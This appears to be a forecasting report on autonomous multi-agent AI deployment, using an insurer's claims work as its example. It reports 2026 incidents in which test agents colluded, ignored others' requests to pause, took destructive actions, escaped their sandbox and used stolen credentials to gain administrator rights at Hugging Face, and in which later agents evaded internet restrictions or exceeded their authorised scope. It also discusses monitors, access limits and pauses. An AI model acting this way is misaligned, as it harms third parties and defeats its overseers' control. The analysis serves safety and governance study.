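The two other actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 must account for nine of the ten runs, or 21% of its 43. That rate is a poor estimate of how often the model would do such things elsewhere. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public offers of collaboration and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI is unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The faulty instructions explain only part of the behaviour, because some agents acted this way even when they had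 what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had also breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests. All these incidents happened in hacking tests, so they are weak evidence of how often an insurer's agents would misbehave. An insurer's agents would normally have safeguards that the tests lacked, and nobody would ask them to break into anything. But they might well have internet access and a shared document store, and some of their tasks would be impossible, such as settling a claim when the only photographs are missing.

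### How groups of agents fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of group failure. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to work together, as when two claims agents each assume the other has checked for fraud. In conflict, their goals differ. The insurer's agent might hold out for a low repair price and the builder's agent for a high one, delaying repairs to the customer's wet ceiling. In collusion, agents cooperate when they shouldn't, for example if an agent that reviews payments learns to approve whatever another agent sends it.

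The Hugging Face incident included all three. Using the message board was collusion, because the test required the agents to work separately. The agents miscoordinated when one agent's automatic updates blocked a queue that others were using, and it ignored their requests to pause. They came into conflict when a few agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

Errors can also spread from one agent to the next. Kim and colleagues estimated the amplification of mistakes made within a task, but at OpenAI a false belief about the test itself spread through the group. In its notes to a successor with the same task, the first agent on the board claimed that the scorer was strict about how agents obtained the flag, and the successor assigned work to others on that basis. Some agents considered themselves "poisoned" because they had seen a flag too early, which made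 them more willing to sacrifice their own tasks. An orchestrator that checked every result would not have helped if it held the same false belief.

Responsibility becomes less clear when agents from different organisations interact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings by how much governance the agents share. Under "singular governance", one organisation controls every agent, as when an insurer runs its own claims pipeline. Under "federated governance", several organisations share an environment and agree on rules, as insurers and builders might in a shared repair marketplace. In "open environments", agents meet on public infrastructure that nobody governs as a whole.

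An insurer can pause every agent in its own pipeline. In a shared marketplace it can pause only its own agents, and must rely on the marketplace's rules to deal with a builder's agent that submits false quotes. On the open internet it may not know who operates the agent it is dealing with. Reid and colleagues conclude that the insurer has less access to the necessary controls in each successive setting, and that no existing organisation is responsible for some of the risks on the open internet.

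OpenAI's agents began under singular governance and then left it. Hugging Face could revoke the agents' access but not switch them off. OpenAI had that power but did not know what the agents were doing. The organisation that was harmed was not the one best placed to prevent the harm, and many experts expect this to be common. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists, who judged AI users and the public to be the most vulnerable to AI's risks but gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for reducing them.

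### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* that the risks to people increase as they hand more control to AI agents. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code without human constraints. They favour agents that leave people some control, and cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People found the mistake by comparing the report with other warning systems.

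The July incident supports their worry but also shows a problem with their remedy. OpenAI had put those agents in what it thought was a closed environment and had not intended to give them full autonomy, but they got out. A rule against building fully autonomous agents would therefore need to cover agents that could become autonomous by escaping their limits, which may include most highly capable ones.

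Another objection is that limits can make later deployment more abrupt and harmful, because the deployment overhang grows if models keep improving while people withhold autonomy. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer lets its agents pay claims of up to £500 and doubles the limit every year. It might discover at £1,000 that forged invoices easily fool them. If a three-year ban instead stopped the agents from paying any claims, competitors might push the insurer straight to £4,000 when the ban ended, and it would learn about the invoices from much larger losses.

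This objection depends on the assumptions that the ban will end and that lessons from weaker agents carry over to stronger ones. Supporters of a permanent ban reject the first. Even people who expect the ban to end could use the years before then to test agents in simulations, where mistakes do less harm. The July tests show, however, that a simulation has to be well sealed.

### Widening autonomy step by step

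OpenAI has long defended "iterative deployment", releasing systems gradually so that people can learn from problems while the stakes are low. Tomašev and colleagues apply a similar idea to individual agents in their proposal for graduated authority. Both approaches suit a gradual takeoff because, if capability rises continuously, early agents should fail in small ways that reveal what later ones might do.

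The agents' unauthorised messages and internet access in May were the kind of early, small failures this approach relies on, but the people who could have acted on them did not understand them in time. Early failures are useful only if somebody notices them, tells the right people and has the authority to stop the work.

It is also hard to tell whether a step in deployment is small when agents work in groups. On 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack when one of them confirmed a way to read Hugging Face's files. The share rose above 90% within hours, with no change in the underlying models. An insurer that moves from ten agents to a thousand may think it is taking a modest step with a familiar system, even though the agents' ability to find and persuade one another has changed greatly.

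OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators agreed in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, but added that it might be the last one we get. If so, waiting for the next small failure would be a poor plan. Supporters of gradual expansion can answer that people learned more about groups of agents from this incident than they would have by refusing to run any. Their case would be stronger if developers decided before each expansion which results would make them stop.

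### Restricting access instead of capability

A third position accepts very capable agents but limits what they can reach. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, represents an agent's effect on the world as:

IKC + KC + C

I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge and C is control, the set of actions that the agent can carry out. Each is scored from 0 to 1. The first term is what the agent achieves by discovering something new, the second is what it achieves with known procedures, and the third is what it can do through access alone. C appears in all three, so an agent with no control has no effect, however intelligent it is. An insurer applies this principle when it lets an agent draft settlements but gives it no access to the payment system.

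Luuk also asks how much faster a more intelligent agent would make discoveries. In his model, an agent repeatedly chooses an idea to test. With probability β it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the ideas are productive, its chance of picking a productive one is:

π = β + (1 − β) × r

If one idea in ten is productive, an agent with β = 0.9 picks a productive idea 91% of the time and one with β = 0.1 does so 19% of the time, so the first progresses 4.8 times as fast. As productive ideas become rarer, the first agent's advantage rises toward a limit of nine times (0.9 ÷ 0.1).

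Compulsory approvals reduce the advantage further, because a clever agent has to wait as long as a less clever one. If one agent needs 90 days to finish a search and another needs ten, the second is nine times as fast. If each must also wait ten days for approvals, the second is only five times as fast. In Luuk's simulation of a purely digital field, adding ten approval checkpoints cut the advantage of the β = 0.9 agent from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

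The ceiling of nine depends on the assumption that intelligence improves the choice of ideas but never the speed of testing them. A better agent might design quicker tests or run many at once. The model also offers the least protection in digital work, which makes up most of what today's agents do. An agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time in the simulated physical field but only 9.4 in the digital one. Luuk acknowledges that digital work weakens his argument and suggests deliberately including physical steps in important processes.

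The incident at OpenAI raises the more basic problem that access restrictions work only if agents can't remove them, and more capable agents are better at finding ways around them. The simulated agents had to wait at every checkpoint, while the real ones gained internet access, stolen credentials and eventually administrator rights. In Luuk's terms, the real agents used intelligence to increase their control. More capable agents may therefore need much stronger access limits, and a developer that can't strengthen those limits fast enough has a reason to slow down capability as well.

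Even so, access controls did end the attack on Hugging Face. When the company revoked the agents' credentials on 13 July, the remaining agents found that the credentials no longer worked, and at least one told the others that its part of the work was over. The insurer has an easier job than OpenAI did, because its agents need access to only a few known systems and it can keep the power to make large payments outside those systems. All three approaches also delay useful work to some extent.

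### Pauses and new controls

OpenAI paused some of its training in August. Axios reported that the pause covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and lasted two weeks. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold and restarted it on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic said in August that it had halted external security tests and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

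OpenAI allowed some research to resume only under new controls. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For its most capable models, the requirement also covers ordinary use with tools. After a severe alert, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 11 July, the agents took about eleven hours to get from their first successful attack on Hugging Face's servers to being able to run their own commands there, so staff would have had time to intervene if a working alarm had alerted them.

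OpenAI is also training agents to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. This training addresses two causes of the incident more directly than monitoring does, but OpenAI has not yet shown how well it works. It might also make agents cooperate less well if they begin to distrust legitimate requests. AISI is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test, and will now require a specific reason for giving agents internet access.

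These measures did not prevent further trouble. By 25 September OpenAI had announced a broader pause on training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI attributed the decision in its report to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Reuters then relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. As of 7 October 2026, it does not appear to have announced a resumption.

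### The legal duty of human oversight

The companies chose those pauses themselves, but the European Union's AI Act will legally require human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Developers will have to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them, and organisations that use them will have to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The law also mentions the danger of relying too much on a system's output. It does not generally require a person to approve each action, so an organisation could comply by having somebody monitor the system with the power to interrupt it.

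Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them, the *National Law Review* reported. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but does not mention settling household claims. The insurer handling the burst pipe claim would therefore probably have no duty under these rules to keep a claims handler, even after 2027. If it did use a high-risk system, it would also have to work out how its overseer could stop a process that depended partly on a builder's agents, which she could not switch off.

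## How soon to expect autonomous multi-agent deployment

Three things must happen before an insurer can let a group of agents settle a given kind of claim without a human handler. The agents must become reliable enough at it. The insurer must reorganise its work around them, for instance by deciding who answers a complaint when no employee has read the file. Customers, regulators and the insurer's own insurers must also permit the arrangement. The time taken by the last two steps is the adoption lag, the time between a capability's arrival and its wide use.

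These delays can overlap. Suppose, for illustration, that reliability takes three years, reorganisation four and permission two. The insurer would wait nine years if they ran one after another, but four if all began today. It can do much of the reorganisation while handlers still approve payments. Permission is harder to start early, because regulators and customers will want a record of good results, which agents can build only once they are reliable.

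### From 50% to 99% success

Under Ord's constant-failure-rate model, an agent's time horizon at 99% success is about one sixty-ninth of its horizon at 50%. An agent that completes half of the tasks of a certain length must therefore increase its horizon 69-fold to complete 99% of them, which takes 6.1 doublings. METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. Other estimates are near four months. This calculation converts the doublings into time for the three success curves compared earlier:

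| Curve | Doublings needed | At 89 days each | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 6.1 | 18 months | 24 months | 43 months |
| METR's curve, with an 80% horizon one-fifth of the 50% horizon | 7.7 | 23 months | 31 months | 54 months |
| Weibull curve with k = 0.6 | 10.2 | 30 months | 41 months | 71 months |

The estimate in the top row is probably too short, because the measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is wider than a constant failure rate implies. Stricter standards take longer to meet. Reaching 99.9% success would take 9.4 doublings even under the constant-rate model, or about 38 months at four months per doubling.

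All the rows assume that the curve keeps its shape as agents improve. METR's tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives some support for this. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. But METR does not publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Faulty tasks would also distort the result, because 1% of a 228-task set is only two or three tasks, and a few broken ones could decide whether an agent passed.

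Groups of agents also need reliable handovers. Under the constant-rate model, dividing a task among four agents doesn't by itself change the chance of success, but the handovers can also fail. Even if the agents made no mistakes in their own parts, each of the three handovers would have to fail less than about once in 300 times for the whole task to succeed 99% of the time.

Some tasks will be ready for autonomous agents much earlier than the average task. METR reports that a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An insurer could let such an agent work alone on the first third if it knew which tasks those were. METR runs each task six times, too few to identify those tasks reliably. An agent with a true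 success rate of only 61% would still succeed on all six runs about 5% of the time.

### Doubling times and the 16-hour limit

The 89-day figure depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although most of the models were the same. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

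Doubling a task's length also doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that difficulty for AI hardly increases from tasks that take people 2 minutes to those that take 30, but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. GPT-4o's horizon was about six minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's was 320 minutes, so more than two of the nearly six doublings between them fell within the easy stretch. Agents whose horizons already exceed 30 minutes will have no such easy stretch on the way to 99%.

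METR calls measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable on this set of tasks. Only 31 of the tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Once an agent completes most of the long tasks, too few harder ones remain to distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 100. This limit matters even to an insurer whose claims are short, because under the constant-rate model an agent with a 16-hour horizon reaches 99% success only on tasks of up to 14 minutes. Reaching 99% on longer tasks would require a horizon too long for this set of tasks to measure reliably.

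In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results from a new set of much longer, more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. These figures have passed through two news outlets. If they are right, and if the working week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 99% horizon is 35 minutes on the constant-rate curve, 12 minutes on METR's curve and 2 minutes on the Weibull curve.

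A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. A doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is somewhat longer than 89 days, but the two figures come from different task sets, so it is too early to say that the slowdown has begun.

The new set also includes work that calls for judgement, and models did much worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single doubling time therefore can't describe progress on everything an autonomous group would have to do, since a person or an AI must also decide which tasks are worth doing.

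### Why software results may not carry over

METR's tasks suit agents unusually well because they are self-contained and a computer can check whether the agent succeeded. METR times people who are skilled but new to the task, so an experienced employee might need much less time for the same work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

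Horizons in other fields have grown at similar exponential rates, but from different levels. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If horizons double every four months, a field whose horizon is a tenth as long as software's is 13 months behind it, and a field at a hundredth is 27 months behind.

Suppose that claims work lags software tenfold, so that an agent with a 40-hour horizon in software has a four-hour horizon with claims. Its horizon would have to double another 2.1 times on the constant-rate curve, 3.7 times on METR's curve or 6.2 times on the Weibull curve before it could settle, with 99% success, claims that take a handler 15 minutes. At four months per doubling, the insurer would wait 8, 15 or 25 months. The tenfold lag is invented, and the insurer would have to measure the real one on its own claims.

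AI companies have begun to publish results from their own daily work, which is messier than benchmark tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the latest figures. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of research tasks of that length without human intervention in March 2026 and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

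These figures make it possible to estimate a doubling time for real work. Under the constant-rate model, the growth in the horizon depends only on the two success rates:

ln(0.23) ÷ ln(0.46) = 1.9

A 1.9-fold increase in seven months is a doubling every 7.6 months. On the longer tasks, the doubling time is 7.3 months. At that pace, moving from 50% to 99% success would take about 45 months. The Weibull curve gives the same answer, because it requires more doublings but also implies that OpenAI's agents are achieving them faster. METR's curve gives 25 to 31 months. So if progress continues at the pace of 2026, OpenAI's agents would take roughly two to four years to reach 99% success on a typical task of a few hours.

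This estimate is based on data from two dates at one company, which measured its own agents. The mix of tasks may also have changed. Cotra and Narayanan discuss how this problem would affect a proposal to track how many real software issues AI resolves. Once AI can handle a type of issue, people use it for all issues of that type, so the remaining issues are the ones it can't handle. If OpenAI's researchers gave their agents harder tasks in October than in March, the agents improved more than the percentages show. If enough tasks were impossible to complete as written, the success rate would stay below 99% however good the agents became.

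Success rates also varied widely by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing software for running finished models. Across broader categories, they succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of infrastructure tasks. It is unexpected that they did better at communication than at programming, because programming is easier to check, but OpenAI may count an acceptable message as a success more readily than working infrastructure.

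Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses the same kind of data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do. He estimates the 80% horizon on real internal work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Some of that gap depends on whose working time is used to measure task length. An expert may do a task up to ten times as fast as the people METR hires, which would leave a factor of three or four for the messiness of real work. Naam also finds that the gap widened between June and October. His evidence is strongest against forecasts that treat benchmark horizons as a direct measure of usable autonomy. It doesn't show how quickly companies could make their work less messy for agents.

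Cost could delay deployment at ordinary firms. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. An insurer will not spend that much to replace a claims handler. In 2025 Narayanan expected cost barriers to fall quickly, but he had seen nothing to suggest that more computation alone would solve reliability problems.

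### AI that speeds up AI research

AI progress may become faster than it was in 2026, because AI is now helping to develop its successors. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying this, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises their findings. Anthropic's models have improved on the company's internal capability index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it.

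If the pace of improvement in real work doubled from now on, the 45-month estimate would shrink to about 23 months. But Anthropic's index is built from benchmark scores, so the pace could double there without doubling in the work Naam describes. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet overall progress only doubled. They may have overestimated their gains, or faster work by individuals may have sped up only part of the company's work.

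Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. That could be compatible with METR's finding about training computation, since companies also spend on staff, data and experiments.

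People still direct the research at Anthropic, and the acceleration has come largely from using models as assistants. Supervised agents can therefore speed up progress a great deal, which weakens the assumption that AI research will accelerate only after a laboratory makes its agents autonomous. However, METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

### What the forecasts are about

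METR's assessment led several forecasters to expect advanced AI much sooner. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes the latest predictions of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The Indian Express also reports OpenAI's target for an automated researcher. At the slow end, Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023. The predictions concern quite different things:

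| Forecast | What it predicts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A "superhuman AI researcher" that can take over AI research | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| OpenAI's target | An AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | March 2028 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | Median of 2047 |
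| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | Median of 2116 |

None of these is a forecast of autonomous multi-agent deployment. The AI Futures predictions concern what AI systems will be able to do. They also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the pauses of 2026 make that assumption less safe. OpenAI's date is a company goal. An automated researcher might well consist of many agents, but people could still approve its experiments, and insurers could still refuse to let agents pay claims.

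The survey comes closer to a forecast of deployment, since full automation of labour requires employers to use the machines. The median date for full automation is 69 years later than the one for machines that outperform people at everything, so respondents seem to expect a very long adoption lag. But that gap is an unstable estimate. Sarma and colleagues note that wording alone can shift answers to the same question by 10 to 15 years. Compared with a survey a year before, the median date for outperforming people was 13 years earlier, and the one for full automation was 48 years earlier. Full automation is also reached only when the last job is automated, whereas an insurer wants to know when one of the first will be.

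The fast forecasts are unstable too. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. METR's assessment was the largest single influence on the group's new predictions. Zvi agrees with the direction but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks the forecasters should have responded months earlier to what the companies were already reporting. Even Paul Christiano, whose definition of a slow takeoff gradualists adopted, now sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very many people or the government will be overthrown. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls that timescale an outlier even among people who worry about extreme risks.

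### Steady progress in AI research and sudden change elsewhere

Paleka (2025) argues in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* that the order in which companies automate work will determine how sudden automation feels. The leading companies most want to automate AI research, because success there speeds up everything that follows, so they constantly look for improvements there and leave few easy gains unused. Other work gets less attention until AI research is largely automated, when companies can apply far more capable systems to it. An AI researcher would experience steady automation, while a teacher or a novelist would see little for years and then a great deal at once. Paleka expects a year or two in which public models could do much more outside AI research than anyone has trained or prompted them to do.

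The argument helps to explain why programming agents are so far ahead, and it is a reason not to judge the future of claims work by its slow progress today. But the commercial reasons to automate other work early are probably stronger than the argument implies. Companies that sell agents to insurers have a strong incentive to find the easy gains in insurance, whatever the laboratories' priorities.

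A sudden improvement in capability could still lead to gradual deployment. If agents became good at handling insurance claims in a single year, an insurer that had not prepared would only then begin to reorganise and seek permission. An insurer that already used supervised agents could move much faster, because it would have the data connections, the error records and perhaps the regulator's trust.

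Cotra and Narayanan disagree about how suddenly such a change would affect the outside world. Cotra worries that companies will apply AI almost exclusively to AI research, so that most of its effects elsewhere come late and are concentrated in a few years. A system that learned flexibly from simulations and internal use might then enter the economy before weaker versions had prepared anyone for it. Narayanan predicts a gradual effect on the world whatever happens inside the companies. He accepts that good transfer from games and simulations to open-ended tasks would be evidence against his view. He would also revise his view substantially if AI companies were already letting their own systems make procurement decisions and move large sums of money.

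### How long reorganisation takes

The case for a long adoption lag comes mainly from the history of earlier technologies. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) describes a framework he developed with Sayash Kapoor. Its last and slowest stage, which follows early adoption, is adaptation, when organisations change their structure to suit the technology. He expects this stage to take decades and says it has hardly begun even in software engineering.

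In his example, factory owners first replaced the central steam engine with an electric power source and kept the rest of the building as it was, which brought little benefit. The large gains came about 40 years later, after owners had learned to put power wherever they needed it and arrange the factory around an assembly line. This reorganization also required new ways of training and hiring workers. An insurer that gives each handler's tasks to an agent, in the same order and with the same forms, may be making the factory owners' mistake.

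Narayanan divides software work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it. Delivery includes testing, maintenance and understanding the code well enough to be accountable for it. Writing was perhaps a third of the work, and is the only part AI is shrinking. In claims work, agents might read files and draft settlements quickly while people still decide which risks to accept and answer to angry customers.

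The electrical precedent probably overstates the delay for the first autonomous systems. Factory owners had to buy machinery and put up buildings, whereas an insurer can try a new workflow on existing computers in a week and abandon it the next. The software company studied by He and colleagues had AI reviewing most of its code changes within roughly a year. A new insurer could also start without a claims department. Decades may be far too long an estimate for one keen firm with one kind of claim, but about right for the economy as a whole, because training, employment contracts and habits of accountability will change more slowly than software.

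Cotra similarly argues that the date AI replaces the last job depends on the most cautious adopters, such as those in medicine and law, while the first large effects depend on the least cautious. Harmful uses may come earliest because regulation and customers' preferences do not hold them back.

Narayanan adds that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings, and running without people. An insurer could thus automate low-stakes claims with a general agent, or high-stakes ones with purpose-built software, but would need people to supervise a general agent that handles large losses. His reason is that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, so the limit would disappear if reliability caught up.

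### Driverless cars as a precedent

Driverless cars show how permission to operate autonomously can spread from place to place. Companies test a car with a safety driver, then remove the driver in one area before trying the next. The car is fully autonomous on some streets and unavailable on others, so some cities had driverless cars long before most did. Stanford HAI reported that companies had deployed such cars on a mass scale by 2026.

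Cotra and Narayanan use self-driving cars to explain why the outside world might limit the speed of progress. A car's failures show up only in real conditions, so the company must wait for the data, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. An AI claims agent could learn from real files while a human handler approves every payment, much as a self-driving car learns with a safety driver.

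The evidence accumulates faster as a fleet grows. Suppose a city will accept at most one serious crash per million miles. A company needs about three million miles without a serious crash to be 95% confident that its cars meet the standard. A fleet of 100 cars that each drive 200 miles a day would cover that distance in 150 days, and a fleet of 1,000 would cover it in 15. These invented figures illustrate why the first area can take years and later ones much less time. Evidence about agents also accumulates faster as more of them are deployed, except in rare kinds of work.

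Permission to operate autonomously may spread faster for AI agents than it has for self-driving cars, because an agent that has proven reliable at one insurer can start at another the same day, without new vehicles or depots. But each insurer has its own policies, software and unwritten rules, so an agent may need to be tested again at each one, as a self-driving car is in each new city. Fraudsters also adapt to a claims agent, so a safe first year is weaker evidence about the second than it would be for a car.

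Self-driving cars are also a precedent mainly for single autonomous systems. Each car can drive safely without sharing a plan with the others, so a fleet's safety record provides little evidence about agents that divide one task and depend on one another's messages. An insurer might get permission to use a thousand separate agents well before it can use a team of agents that assign work among themselves.

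### Estimates by domain

The dates in the following table are a judgement based on this evidence, and no study has produced them. Each is an estimate of when organisations will commonly let groups of agents finish ordinary work without a person checking it, whether the agents cooperate or work side by side. The first examples will come earlier, and some already exist. The dates assume no long pause in AI development and no sudden jump to AI that surpasses people at everything. Small household insurance claims probably belong with customer service, while large or disputed ones have more in common with medicine, because mistakes are costly and hard to reverse.

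| Domain | Likely form | Rough date for common autonomous use | Main delay | What would change the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Cooperating groups that make well-tested, reversible changes; people approve risky releases | 2027–2029 | Reliability where tests miss mistakes | Unaided success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks above 80% by mid-2027 (earlier), or still below 60% (later) |
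| Customer service | Many copies of one agent, each with its own customer; people take unusual or costly cases | 2027–2030 | Consistency and resistance to fraud | Agents that repeat nearly all their successes when customers rephrase requests or try to deceive them |
| Scientific research | Supervised groups in most fields; autonomous groups for computer experiments with checkable results | 2028–2032 for computer experiments, later for choosing what to study | Judgement, and the time that physical experiments take | METR's staff finding AI-designed tests useful, or agents' choices of research direction outperforming experts' |
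| Medicine | Groups of agents for paperwork; single supervised agents for diagnosis and treatment | After 2032 for clinical decisions | Permission, including trials that can take 10 to 15 years for new treatments | A large trial in which patients do as well with unsupervised agents as with clinicians, followed by a regulator's approval |
| Physical work | Driverless vehicles, one area at a time; other robots in controlled settings or under supervision | Already under way for vehicles; after 2032 for varied work in homes and on building sites | Reliability in unfamiliar places | Robots that complete nearly all ordinary tasks in homes they have never entered before |
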